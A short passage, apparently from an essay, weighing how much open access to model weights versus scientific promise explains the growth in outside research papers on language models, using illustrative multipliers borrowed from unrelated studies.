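Promise and everything else would have to account for a factor of 4.9 with the smaller effect, or 2.1 with the larger one. Neither study was about language models, so these figures are illustrations rather than estimates. The tools' true effect could be smaller or larger than either study's effect, but larger is more likely because outsiders had no access at all to the weights of many earlier models.

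The tools can't explain nearly all of the growth, because usable weights existed for years before the boom and some topics that took few resources to study never became popular. Scientific promise can't either, because outsiders could not have fine-tuned or patched models without the weights, however good their reasons. But the tools and scientific promise may each have been needed for more than half of the extra papers.
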